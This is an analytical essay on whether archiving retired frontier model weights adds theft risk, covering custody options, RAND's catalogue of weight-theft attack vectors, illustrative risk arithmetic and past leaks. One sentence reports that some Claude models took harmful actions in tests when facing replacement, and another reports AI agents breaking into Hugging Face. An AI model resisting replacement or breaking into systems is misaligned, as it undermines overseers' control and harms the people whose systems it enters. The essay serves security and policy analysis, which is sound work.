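# Security risks of keeping additional copies of frontier model weights in research archives

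## Model weights, retired models and the proposals to archive them

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a program whose behaviour comes almost entirely from a very long list of numbers called weights. Training starts with roughly random weights and adjusts them, over a huge quantity of text, until the model predicts what comes next well enough to be useful. Anyone with the trained weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The companies that build frontier models (models at or near the highest capability available when they come out) mostly offer closed models, keeping the weights private and selling access over the internet.

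When a company withdraws a closed model, people outside the company can no longer use it, and researchers cannot repeat the experiments they ran on it. Some people therefore want a third party to preserve the weights. This could be an escrow agent, who may use or release them only under agreed conditions, or a research archive, which would let later researchers study the old models. The main objection is that weights are valuable and every further copy gives thieves another target. The strength of that objection depends on what the archive copies, who holds the copy and what the holder can do with it.

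### The file, and what its holder can do

The size of a model's file depends on how many weights it has. At 16-bit precision, a common format, each weight takes two bytes, so GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model from 2020, fills about 350 gigabytes. OpenAI has never published the number of weights in GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. In *GPT-4*, Thompson (2023) gives an unofficial estimate of 1.76 trillion, but he also quotes a report by the news site Semafor that put it at 1 trillion. At the higher figure, the file would be roughly 3.5 terabytes, which would fit on a single large hard drive and take about eight hours to send over a one-gigabit connection.

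Running a model costs much more than storing it. The weights have to be held in the fast memory of AI chips, and just loading 3.5 terabytes takes 44 chips with 80 gigabytes each, a usual size when GPT-4 was new. This difference in cost explains a good deal about what developers have been willing to promise.

A researcher can also learn more from holding the weights file than from querying the model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines a closed model as a system that takes in text, puts it through a hidden procedure and gives text back. Besides the language model, that procedure may include a system prompt (instructions that the provider places ahead of the user's question), filters on the output, a web search or a calculator. Without the weights, a researcher who sees an odd answer cannot run the language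 model alone to find out whether it or another part of the system produced that answer.

The holder can also read the probability that the model gives to every possible next word. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of medical diagnosis, where a doctor would want to know how confident the model is in its top diagnosis. Most methods for estimating that confidence need these probabilities. A user can ask a closed model how sure it is, but a "90%" in its written answer is not guaranteed to match the model's internal probability.

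White-box access covers not only the probabilities but also the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes on its way to an answer, and the gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would alter the result. Research on a model's internal mechanisms requires this access, and Michaelov and colleagues rate closed models as insufficient for it. They rate open-weight models as sufficient only sometimes, because some questions also require the training data or the training code.

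Besides the weights, an archive would need the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model reads), a full description of the architecture, and working code. These would preserve the model but not the product. A historian who wants to know what ChatGPT told people in 2023 would also need the system prompt and filters from that year. *Preserving the Past, Generating the Future*, written from the archivists' perspective, similarly distinguishes the layer that users see from the logic behind it, and treats archiving them as two quite different jobs.

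The last difference is control over how the model is used. A provider can log queries, refuse some of them and close accounts. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines without these controls, and can also retrain it, including to undo its refusals. This freedom is useful to researchers, but it would also be useful to a thief.

### What withdrawal does to earlier research

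The results of an experiment on a language model apply to later use only if the model's name still refers to the same model, and with closed models it often does not. Michaelov and colleagues cite the example of a study by Chen and others, which tested the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on identifying prime numbers. Performance varied by up to 60% between versions with the same name.

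That result leaves open whether the models had become worse at arithmetic or had only changed how they answered, and whether other numbers would have produced a different result. The natural next step is to rerun the test with better controls, but nobody outside OpenAI can do this for GPT-3.5 because both versions that Chen and colleagues studied are gone from the service. Readers can still check the published answers for counting errors, but they cannot ask the old versions new questions. Michaelov and colleagues write that research on a retired model "expires" with it.

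The main argument for archives is that research findings about a model become harder to check once the model is lost. This is a good argument, but it does not apply to every finding. If a paper claims only that a model once did a certain thing, a record of the model doing it is enough. The model is also not needed to check a solution it proposed if people can verify that solution themselves, as with a proof. The loss affects claims about how a model generally behaves, how it compares with another, or why it does what it does.

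The replication argument is limited because much of this research doesn't need a custodian outside the company. Michaelov and colleagues point out that a provider could solve much of the problem itself by letting users specify the exact version, committing to keep old versions available for a reasonable period, and giving some assurance that it is doing so. They knew of no provider that did this. If one did, a researcher could rerun the prime-number test without anyone outside the company having access to the weights. Researchers need the weights themselves when they have to separate the language model from the system around it or examine its internals.

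The same weights can produce different outputs on different hardware, with different software versions, or after quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory. For its copies to support exact replication, an archive would have to record how the developer ran the model, and companies rarely disclose that.

### Four custody arrangements

People who say that a retired model should be "preserved" may mean any of four arrangements, which differ greatly in their security implications. The most important difference is whether the arrangement creates an additional copy, meaning one made for the archive or escrow beyond those the developer already keeps for serving customers and for backup. The custodian is the organisation that physically holds a copy or the keys to it.

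| Arrangement | Additional copy? | Custodian | What outside researchers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer keeps the file | No | The developer | Nothing, unless the developer brings the model back |
| The developer keeps the model running for some users | No, but serving copies stay online for longer | The developer, along with any cloud company whose machines it rents | Text answers, as a rule |
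| A third party holds the file in escrow | Yes | The escrow agent | Nothing until the agreed conditions arise |
| An archive holds the file and serves researchers | Yes, and probably several | The archive | Experiments on the model, possibly with white-box access |

A model that stays in service gets a "no" because nobody new receives the weights, so by the definition there is no additional copy. But continued service keeps the weights on machines that answer customers all day, past the date when the developer would otherwise have taken them down. A file on those machines is more exposed than the same file on a disconnected drive.

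Escrow and archiving both create a copy of the weights outside the developer. Escrow mainly protects against the developer going bankrupt, changing hands or losing interest, so the escrow agent can leave the file untouched for years. An archive that serves researchers has to load the weights onto working machines repeatedly, for people who do not work for the developer.

An archive may also hold more than one copy of the weights. A librarian writing in Inside Higher Ed on the preservation of AI lists the core practices of digital preservation, including fixity checking (recomputing a file's digital fingerprint to confirm that it hasn't changed) and storing copies in geographically separate places. Separate copies protect against disk failures and fires. Following this standard archival practice for closed weights costs money, as it does for web pages and scanned books, but it also creates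 more places to guard.

A fifth option is to publish the weights, as some users have demanded. After OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT, the #keep4o community, a campaign of people attached to that model, called on the company to release text-only weights of the models concerned. Publication would solve the replication problem and leave no secret to protect, but it would be irrevocable, since a developer cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

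### What the developers have promised

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has publicly committed to more than OpenAI has. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 4, 2025), the company promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models it deploys for significant internal use from then on. It promised to keep them for at least as long as the company exists.

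Anthropic gives four reasons for its commitment to preserve the weights of retired models. Research is lost when models are retired, users become attached to particular models, and models may have interests of their own. The fourth reason is safety: in tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Anthropic describes the commitment as small and cheap, which is surely right for storage. It says it still retires models because the cost of keeping them available to the public rises roughly in line with their number.

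The commitment gives science only limited protection. It keeps open the possibility of bringing a model back, but gives outside researchers no right to use the weights. It lasts only for "the lifetime of the company", yet insolvency is one of the cases in which a researcher would most want somebody else to have a copy. Outsiders also cannot verify from the promise alone that the weights still exist, though cryptographic proofs of retention might help.

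Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024 and retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process under these commitments. Anthropic has kept the model available as well as storing it. According to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still reach it on the company's website, and others can apply for access through the API, the interface by which programs query a model. Anthropic says it intends to grant these requests liberally. A researcher who ran a text experiment on Opus 3 in 2024 therefore has a fair chance of repeating it, unlike one who used GPT-3.5. Researchers cannot use this access to study the model's internals, because it provides only the model's answers. Anthropic says it chose Opus 3 partly because researchers and users were unusually fond of it, and that it is not committing to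 do the same for every later model.

OpenAI's best-known statement about keeping retired models' weights is a social media post by its chief executive, Sam Altman. In a farewell to GPT-4 when it left ChatGPT, he wrote that OpenAI would keep its weights "on a special hard drive" to give to historians one day, as TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4* reported. Taken literally, this goes beyond Anthropic's commitment, because it would put an additional copy in the hands of outsiders. But he gave no date or conditions, and he was writing about only one model. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked whether the company puts GPT-4o's weights in cold storage or permanently deletes them after deprecation, which Altman's remark about GPT-4 does not answer.

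"Retired" can mean several things. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that GPT-4o and three other models would leave ChatGPT on February 13, and that nothing would change in the API for the time being. According to a later OpenAI help page, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, they remain in the API. But a VentureBeat article is headlined *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. These accounts may both be right. Several versions have been called GPT-4o (Michaelov and colleagues list three dated ones), and a company can withdraw one and keep the rest, which would still leave researchers who used the withdrawn version without access to it.

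### Proposals for a custodian outside the company

In *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history and facilitate research*, published in Nature Communications, Johnson and Obradovich (2024) made the academic case by calling on developers and policy makers to devise better ways of withdrawing commercial models. They accept that developers have a reasonable interest in restricting access to outdated models, but weigh it against the value of preserving technological developments and of research "across versions", which suffers first because a comparison needs both models. By addressing policy makers as well as companies, they treat withdrawal as a matter for public rules and not only corporate goodwill.

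Little has been written about the idea. In an essay on the forum LessWrong about the disappearance of hosted models, Vale called the topic very under-analysed and had found no notable discussion of it besides Johnson and Obradovich's. A commenter added that older models are needed for AI safety research, because many theoretical arguments for expecting AI systems to develop bad goals predict differences between models, and nobody can test those predictions without the older ones. The commenter doubted that any frontier laboratory would release old models under an open licence, and tentatively suggested a central charitable foundation.

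Something close to that foundation now exists, at least on paper. Internet Archive Switzerland, an independent non-profit under Swiss law, launched on May 5, 2026 in the Abbey Archives of St. Gallen, according to Lenz & Staehelin's *Launch of Internet Archive Switzerland*. It shares the mission of the Internet Archive in San Francisco, whose Wayback Machine stores old web pages. One of its first projects is a Gen AI Archive, run with the School of Computer Science at the University of St. Gallen and directed by Professor Damian Borth. The plan is to preserve the models as well as their outputs, according to heise's *Humanity's Memory*.

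In its launch announcement, the Internet Archive (2026) said that the project's partners "aim to begin archiving AI models". It named no model already in the collection and no developer that had agreed to deposit one, so the announcement gives no indication that the archive holds closed weights.

Closed model weights are hard to archive because they are hard to obtain, not because the files are too large. The Arctic Code Vault, a software archive that GitHub set up in Svalbard in 2020, holds 21 terabytes on 186 reels of film, according to *Preserving the Past, Generating the Future*. That is enough space for about six files of GPT-4's estimated size. The Wayback Machine can copy a public web page without the owner's help, but closed weights never appear on a public page, and an archive can lawfully obtain them only if the developer hands them over. Open-weight models are much easier to archive.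 Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to store their own copies even of these where they can, because downloads can disappear too. An archive could start with these models now, and a thief who broke in could steal only what anyone could have downloaded while the model was public. A developer asked to provide closed weights will want to know who else could get access to them.

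## The objection that an archived copy adds a theft risk

People who oppose an archive on security grounds seldom spell out the whole argument. It has five premises:

1. Whoever has the weights can use the model without its developer's safeguards.
2. A further copy adds routes by which a thief could reach the weights.
3. An archive defends its copy less well than the developer does.
4. Nobody can undo a theft, and an archive prolongs the period in which one can happen.
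5. The added risk outweighs the gain to research.

The best evidence on the first two comes from RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, which interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry about how an attacker might steal a frontier model's weights. RAND wrote for the companies that build the models. There is much more argument than evidence about how well an archive would defend its copy and what the research is worth.

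### What a thief still needs

Model weights are the product of a developer's spending on computing power, training data and years of algorithmic improvement. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who steals the weights avoids that spending and, according to RAND, needs only two things besides the file.

To use stolen weights, a thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. In 2024, RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights because it is a small amount of information that many engineers need to know, and a thief might even infer it from how the weights are arranged.

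The price per token leaves out the fixed cost of obtaining enough chips to load the model. The figure of 44 chips for GPT-4 assumed 16-bit precision, but RAND points out that models still perform decently at 4 bits per weight. At that precision the same model would fit on 11 chips, which a moderately well-funded criminal group could presumably rent. So the hardware requirement would stop a lone amateur with a laptop, but probably not the people most likely to succeed at such a theft.

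The first premise therefore holds for a large closed model. Sella Nevo of RAND and Dan Lahav of Pattern Labs, who helped write the report, told SecurityWeek for *AI Weights* that stealing the weights removes "a huge barrier" to recreating a model and using it however one likes.

The best reply to this objection is that stealing a model matters only if it lets the thief do something new. If an equally capable open-weight model exists, the thief could have downloaded that instead. RAND accepts this argument in the extreme case, seeing no value in guarding particular copies of a model once its developer has published the weights. Theft of a retired closed model also matters less as newer models overtake it, though how quickly this happens is a separate question.

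Archives also pose a problem of their own, because a useful deposit includes working code and documentation as well as weights. A thief who broke in would get the model and the means of running it together. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), observes that design know-how, unlike weights, generally cannot be isolated as a single file. It is spread across source code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A well-documented deposit would gather some of it in one place. If the developer still uses the same techniques in its current models, the documentation of a retired model could be more sensitive than its weights. An archive could reduce this problem by storing the code and documents separately from the weights, under separate controls.

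### Thirty-eight ways to steal weights

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, its term for methods an attacker could use to reach and remove weights, and sorts them into nine categories. It included a method if it found evidence that somebody had used it successfully in a real attack. It also included some methods with little public evidence if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely, or if several of them said such attacks had happened in secret. RAND wrote the list for AI developers, so the last column below, which applies it to archives, is not a RAND finding.

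| RAND's category | Vectors | One example | What a separate archive could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attacking software whose owner has not installed a fix | More servers to keep up to date |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a login | Archive staff and researchers with logins |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Breaking the encryption or login system itself | A second login and key system |
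| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding an additional, less secure copy | The archived copy |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers | A second place to query the model, if the archive runs it |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Getting data out of a machine with no network connection | The transfer from developer to archive |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Breaking into the building | At least one more building |
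| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Compromising a vendor that has access to the data | The archive's own suppliers |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or threatening an employee | More people to approach |

An archive would enlarge the attack surface (all the people, machines, software and places through which an attacker could reach the weights) for every category of attack, though it would not necessarily double the risk. A disconnected drive in a vault is almost useless to someone sending fraudulent emails, and an archive that never runs the model gives attackers no answers to imitate. But RAND warns that strength against one category does not make up for weakness against another, so an archive with excellent encryption and a careless guard would still have a serious problem.

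One of the 38 attack vectors in RAND's report, "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data", matches the archive objection almost exactly. RAND warns that other copies may get less monitoring and protection than the main one. The security team may not know that a copy exists, or may not have spent enough on protecting it. RAND's examples from outside AI include a stolen laptop and a dropped USB stick. RAND also says that attackers can still steal weights from an otherwise well-defended organisation if a less secure copy exists.

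RAND advises centralising all copies on a limited number of systems that control and monitor access, because it considers this "a prerequisite for many other forms of security and control". If a security team doesn't know a copy exists, it can't log access to it, check who still has permission to open it, or notice an unusual transfer from the machine that holds it.

This advice only partly supports the objection. Even at the stricter end of its five security levels, RAND allows separate copies for training, research and serving customers, and several protected sites that each hold the weights. It objects to copies that employees make for their own convenience. For deliberate copying, it recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each case and fix the number of copies in advance. A developer could follow the same procedure to deposit a copy in an archive. That copy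 would be approved and counted, unlike a forgotten file on a researcher's server.

But at those same stricter levels, RAND says that third parties should have no access to the weights. Read literally, that rules out an outside archive, however carefully it keeps records. RAND is not entirely consistent about outsiders, because one of the five settings in which it considers how to protect weights is a separate organisation running the model on its own premises. Still, anyone who proposes an archive for a model that needs this much protection is asking for an exception to RAND's advice and should say what would replace the rule.

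### What counts as an additional copy

How many copies an archive adds depends on what counts as a copy. For security purposes, a copy is any data from which somebody could rebuild a usable version of the weights, and it is additional if it would not exist without the archive. This includes compressed versions. A file with 4 bits per weight is a quarter of the size of the 16-bit original and would still be useful to a thief.

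When judging theft risk, it makes more sense to count the places with their own defences than to count files. A developer with many customers runs many serving replicas, the sets of machines that answer customers. Each holds a copy of the weights, but these don't count as additional copies here. The replicas usually share software, login systems and a security team, so an attacker who gets into one can often get into the rest, and a hundredth replica adds little risk. An archive with its own staff, building and software adds a set of defences that can fail independently, so a single archived copy can matter even when the developer already runs many replicas.

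An offline backup is also a copy, but it is not an additional one if the developer would have made it anyway. A second backup made for the archive and stored in its vault is additional. The two drives might be identical, but different people can access them.

An encrypted file without its key is harder to classify as a copy. If the encryption is sound, a thief who takes only the file cannot use it, so security depends on protecting the key. But RAND notes that an attacker with physical access to a machine can install something that captures passwords or keys the next time a legitimate user logs in. The encrypted file is best treated as part of a copy, which becomes complete wherever the file and key are together. An escrow agent that never holds the key adds much less theft risk than an archive that decrypts the file every week for researchers.

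Splitting a file among several sites can reduce the risk of theft a great deal or very little, depending on the method. Cutting it into four pieces leaves each site with a quarter of the real weights. RAND cautions that even a portion of a model, such as 25 percent, might provide dangerous capabilities, because some models consist of many partly separate components. Secret-sharing methods divide a file mathematically so that any set of pieces too small to rebuild it reveals nothing about the weights.

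### An illustration with invented numbers

Nobody has published a reliable yearly probability that a given developer's weights will be stolen, so the figures in this example are made up and show only how the risks combine. If a developer that is still serving a model has a 3% chance each year of having the weights stolen, its chance of getting through ten years without a theft is 0.97^10, or about 74%. The chance of at least one theft in the decade is therefore about 26%.

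Now add an archive with its own yearly risk, independent of the developer's. For the weights to stay secret, both have to get through every year. If *p* is the developer's yearly risk, *q* the archive's and *n* the number of years, then:

chance of at least one theft = 1 − [(1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)]ⁿ

| Situation | Developer's yearly risk | Archive's yearly risk | At least one theft in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
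| Model in service, no archive | 3% | none | 26% |
| Model in service, well-defended archive | 3% | 1% | 33% |
| Model in service, badly defended archive | 3% | 10% | 74% |
| Model retired, no archive | 1% | none | 10% |
| Model retired, well-defended archive | 1% | 1% | 18% |
| Model retired, badly defended archive | 1% | 10% | 68% |

In the first three rows, the well-defended archive adds about 7 percentage points to the risk of theft, and the badly defended one adds about 48. Both archives hold the same file, so a policy maker can learn very little from the number of copies without an estimate of how well each custodian would protect its own.

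In the last three rows, the developer's risk is assumed to fall to 1% when it withdraws the model, because it switches off the serving replicas and keeps only an offline backup. Total risk with a good archive is then 18%, compared with 26% for a model in service without one. The weights are therefore safer after retirement even with the extra copy, but the reduction comes entirely from retirement, which would have lowered the risk to 10% without an archive.

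If the developer is going to withdraw a model anyway, the fair comparison is between 10% and 18%. The fall in risk can be attributed to the archive only if it allows a withdrawal that would not otherwise have happened. Such cases are plausible, since Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 available after its formal retirement, partly because researchers and users were fond of it. If a developer kept a model online only for researchers, moving those researchers to a well-defended archive and shutting down the service could reduce the total risk.

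The calculation also assumes that the two risks are independent, which they rarely would be. The archive and the developer might use the same brand of server or the same machine-learning software, so one newly discovered flaw could expose both. If each custodian's yearly risk stays the same, this overlap lowers the chance of at least one theft. In the extreme case, the archive (1% a year) suffers a theft only in years when the developer (3% a year) also suffers one, and the ten-year figure returns to 26%, the same as for the developer alone.

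The more worrying possibility is that a connection between the two organisations raises the risk at one or both of them. An attacker might steal a password at the archive that works on the developer's transfer system, or pose as an archivist to get help from the developer's staff. If the connection raises the developer's risk from 3% to 4% while the archive's stays at 1%, the combined ten-year risk rises from 33% to about 40%. A developer can largely avoid this increase by delivering the file once, on a physical drive, and leaving no permanent link between the two networks.

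"At least one theft" is a crude measure because it counts a theft by a foreign intelligence service that keeps the weights to itself the same as a theft by a criminal who posts them online. If the intelligence service has already stolen the developer's copy, a second theft by the criminal could still do a lot of additional harm.

### Whether an archive would be easier to rob

No published comparison of archives and AI developers seems to exist, so the third premise rests on general considerations, several of which favour the objection. A frontier developer has large revenues and a strong commercial motive to protect its models, while a university library or a charity has neither. The measures that RAND associates with stopping organised criminals and insiders include a security team of at least two dozen people, more than the entire staff of many archives. In its 2026 work on design know-how,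 RAND adds that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" what it asks for at the lower levels, whereas a new archive would have to build the same protections from nothing.

An archive that took deposits from several companies would also be a more attractive target than one would expect from its budget, because a thief could steal all of their retired models in one break-in. RAND warns that organisations will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of cyber or physical operations on their own soil. That applies to developers too, but an archive founded to serve researchers internationally may have more choice of location.

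An archived copy, however, is easier to protect than a commercial model. A developer has to keep its commercial models online to serve customers at all hours, and RAND treats this as a serious constraint on how far the developer can isolate them. SecurityWeek quotes the 2024 assessment that protecting internet-connected models against the most capable attackers "is currently not feasible". An archive can keep its copy on a disconnected machine for years and limit access to a handful of people. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about whether a working AI company could reduce the number of people with access to the low tens.

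Much of that advantage disappears when the archive lets researchers work with the weights. Each session loads the weights onto a running machine, and RAND notes that popular software for studying a model's internals gives its user full access to them. A busy research archive is therefore much more exposed to theft than a sealed escrow deposit, even if the same organisation runs both.

A developer's systems usually hold something more valuable to an attacker than a retired model, so the developer probably faces more attempts, and more skilful ones, than an archive of old models would. This counts in the archive's favour, but it isn't reliable protection, because a thief who can't get into the developer's systems may settle for an easier target, such as the archive.

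The comparison with the developer also matters less than it appears to in the objection, because the useful figure is the archive's own yearly risk. In the illustration, the good archive is three times as safe as the developer that is still serving the model, and it still adds 7 points. An archive can add an unacceptable risk even if it is better defended than the developer, and a worse-defended archive can hold something that hardly anyone would want to steal.

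### Theft and deletion are both permanent

Recovering a stolen hard drive doesn't undo the theft of model weights if the thief has already copied them. RAND describes at least one of the most capable models of its time as "irreversibly leaked".

The victim may not know about the theft. SecurityWeek points out that skilled attackers can copy the weights without altering the original file. RAND notes that most of the more advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them, so the public record understates what is happening. An archive's own history is therefore a poor guide to its security. Even if every theft were discovered immediately, an archive with a 10% yearly risk of theft would have about a 35% chance of going ten years without one.

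The risk of theft also accumulates over time. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one theft over fifty years is about 40%, and fifty years isn't long for an archive. This assumes a constant yearly risk, which is doubtful because attackers and defences both improve, and interest in any particular old model presumably fades.

The argument that an archive prolongs exposure to theft is also weaker when the developer keeps the weights anyway. Anthropic has promised to preserve its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so those models are already exposed indefinitely. An archive prolongs the exposure only if the developer deletes its own copy or goes out of business. Even bankruptcy might not destroy the weights, since they could pass to whoever bought the company's assets, and that buyer might have no security staff.

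The strongest answer to the fourth premise is that deletion is irreversible too. If a developer destroys the only copy of a model, no later researcher can get it back, even if the model would by then have been harmless. Because both losses would be permanent, there is a good case for keeping the weights offline for now and depositing them in an archive later, when people know more about what the model can do and newer models have overtaken it. Researchers would go without the model in the meantime, and the developer may go out of business or change its mind before then. But waiting avoids both losses for a while, which neither immediate deposit nor immediate deletion does.

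### Weighing the added risk against the research

The fifth premise is a comparison. Let *G* be the value of the research the archive makes possible, *H* the harm a theft would do, and *d* the amount by which the archive raises the chance of a theft. On an ordinary cost-benefit view, the archive is worth having if *G* is greater than *d* × *H*, ignoring running costs.

In the illustration, the well-defended archive of a retired model raises the ten-year risk of theft by nearly 9 percentage points, so it would be worth having if the harm from a theft was less than about twelve times the value of the research. The badly defended archive raises the risk by 59 points, and would be worth having only if the harm was less than about 1.7 times that value. These ratios are as unreliable as the invented figures they are based on. But they show that a well-defended archive could be worth having even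 if a theft would do considerably more harm than the research does good, and that a badly defended one could be worth having only for models that are close to harmless.

There is no reliable estimate of either *G* or *H*. On harm, RAND calls the assessment of whether a model poses a large-scale risk to society "a nascent field", and says that its security levels do not by themselves imply how much security any model needs. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reported that experts also disagree about how dangerous leaked weights are and how far to restrict them. Developers have a commercial reason to keep weights secret regardless of the danger to the public, so their warnings about theft are not impartial evidence, though they may be correct.

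The archive's research benefits should count only if researchers could not get them from a developer that kept exact versions available: access to the model's internals where the developer refuses it, independence from the developer's goodwill, and survival of the model if the company fails. These benefits are real but narrower than "reproducible science", and for some models nobody may ever need them.

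A cost-benefit rule of this kind also works poorly for the most dangerous models. If a stolen model could help kill a great many people, even a 1% increase in the chance of theft might outweigh any research an archive could plausibly support. The people exposed to that harm would mostly not be the researchers who benefited, and nobody would have asked them whether they accepted the risk. The security objection therefore holds for such a model almost regardless of the archive's budget.

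Most retired models are probably not in that position, and for them the added route to theft is not enough on its own to rule out an archived copy. Developers accept the same kind of risk whenever they make a backup, because they think the protection against loss is worth it. The objection depends mainly on two further claims: that a thief could do serious harm with this particular model, and that there is a substantial chance of theft from this particular archive. The first claim is false if an equally capable open-weight model is already available, and theft from even an archive with mediocre security would then do little damage.

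## What past leaks and break-ins show about copies held outside the developer

A few incidents bear on the claim that weights would be easier to steal from an archive than from a developer. Weights that Meta and Mistral had given to selected outsiders leaked onto the internet in 2023 and 2024. In April 2026 a small group reportedly used a restricted Claude model without permission, through a contractor's access, and in July AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts other people's model files. Theft has also happened inside a developer, where a Google engineer spent about a year copying trade secrets. None of these incidents is a confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights, so they are only analogies for such a theft from an archive.

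### Two leaks of weights that outsiders were allowed to have

In February 2023, Meta let outsiders apply for access to its language model LLaMA. CyberScoop reported that Meta said it would approve applicants case by case, and that selected researchers received the full weights, which let them retrain the model for any purpose. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that government officials and members of civil society could also get access.

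The arrangement lasted about a week. Somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies spread by torrent. People who download a file by torrent also share it with others, so Meta had no single server to shut down. Somebody also submitted a request to add the link to Meta's own code page. According to Vice, this was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

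As far as anyone knows, the leaker didn't have to break into anything. Meta controlled who received the file but couldn't stop recipients from copying it. Analytics India Magazine claimed that the leaker had left a personal identifier in the files, which Meta could use to trace the source, but nobody seems to have verified this. Even if it is true, the identifier didn't prevent the leak or help to reverse it, and the magazine noted that the torrent was still up days later.

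The second leak came in January 2024, when a model called Miqu appeared on 4chan. Some users suspected that Mistral, a French AI company known for releasing models without fanfare, had leaked it deliberately. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model, VentureBeat reported. He said Mistral had made the old model to start working quickly with a few selected customers.

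Mistral considered the model old, and had built it on Llama 2, which Meta had already published. Yet The Decoder reported that in most of the first tests by users, it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model at the time. On one benchmark, only GPT-4 beat it. These were quick tests by enthusiasts, so the results deserve some scepticism. Still, a developer can withdraw a model that is as good as anything the public can download, so an archive can't assume that a withdrawn model is harmless.

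The leak also confirms that a compressed copy is worth stealing. Miqu has 70 billion weights, which at 4 bits each take up about 35 gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick.

Both leakers gave the files away, which suggests that an archive of retired models should take seriously the risk of an insider who leaks out of conviction. Some people sincerely believe that a model they care about should belong to everyone, as the #keep4o campaign's demand for published weights showed. An archivist or visiting researcher who shared that belief might see leaking the file as a rescue. Security planners tend to think of bribes and threats, which are both on RAND's list of attack methods, but such a person would need no payment and might have an excellent academic record.

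### Handing out copies and guarding one

When many people hold a file, one careless or disloyal recipient is enough to leak it. Meta and Mistral gave people files to keep, but an archive could let people work on its file without giving them copies, which carries very different risks.

A simple calculation shows how quickly the risk grows. Suppose that each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, independently of the others. That figure is invented, and it is generous to the recipients. With *N* recipients, the chance of at least one leak during the year is:

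1 − 0.999ᴺ

For ten recipients, this comes to about 1%, the same as the yearly risk of the well-defended archive in the earlier illustration. It rises to nearly 10% for a hundred recipients and 63% for a thousand. For a developer with a thousand recipients to have even a 50% chance of avoiding a leak that year, each recipient would need a 99.93% chance of not leaking.

The LLaMA leak is weak evidence about how trustworthy researchers are, because nearly all the recipients may have behaved perfectly. It is much stronger evidence against any scheme that works only if every recipient does.

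Mistral's leak is harder to explain by the number of recipients alone, because Mensch spoke of only a few selected customers. But each customer was an organisation, and the leaker was an employee of one of them. A developer with three customers may be trusting several hundred people, most of whom it has never met, so *N* should count everyone who can copy the file.

An archive can keep the number of people who can reach the weights low even if it serves many researchers. Five administrators might have access to the stored file while five hundred researchers run experiments without ever receiving a copy. This depends largely on whether the controls stop researchers from downloading the weights. If an archive sent the weights to every approved applicant, as Meta did with LLaMA, the LLaMA leak would be a direct precedent.

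Marking the copies has some value even though it didn't prevent either leak. If a developer deposits a copy with a watermark that its own copies lack, and the weights later appear online, investigators can tell whether they came from the archive. This gives the archive a reason to be careful, and the developer can't blame it for a leak of the developer's own copies. But a watermark that alters some of the weights could interfere with exact replication, so the developer would need to tell researchers about it and perhaps test whether it changes the model's answers.

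### Claude Mythos Preview and the contractor's login

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but withheld it from general release because of its offensive cyber capabilities, according to The Next Web. A handful of people in a private online chat reportedly began using it the same day. Bloomberg first reported the access two weeks later. According to SiliconANGLE's (2026) summary of that report, the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that did evaluation work for Anthropic. Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

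Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence that the activity extended beyond that environment or affected its core systems. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone took the weights. The group could use the model, but Anthropic could still cut off its access, which a developer cannot do to someone who has a copy of the weights.

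The incident still supports part of the security objection. Anthropic had restricted this model because it considered it dangerous, and the restriction reportedly failed on the first day. Fortune (2026) reported that the group was still using the model, though not for cyberattacks. Two weeks of unauthorised use of a model with that kind of ability could do plenty of damage, even if nobody stole the weights.

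The failure seems to have been in a contractor's access to the model, and there is no sign that the contractor was responsible for storing the weights. Unlike an escrow agent who keeps a sealed file and gives nobody a login, an archive that runs experiments for researchers would face this risk, and its users might have white-box access.

Fortune added that the group had guessed where to find the model partly from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up. A leak at one supplier thus reportedly helped people misuse another supplier's access. An archive would hold similar information about its depositors, such as how a company names its systems or transfers its files. It should keep as little of this as it can, because the details could help an attacker reach the developer's current models even if the archive's weights stayed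 safe.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

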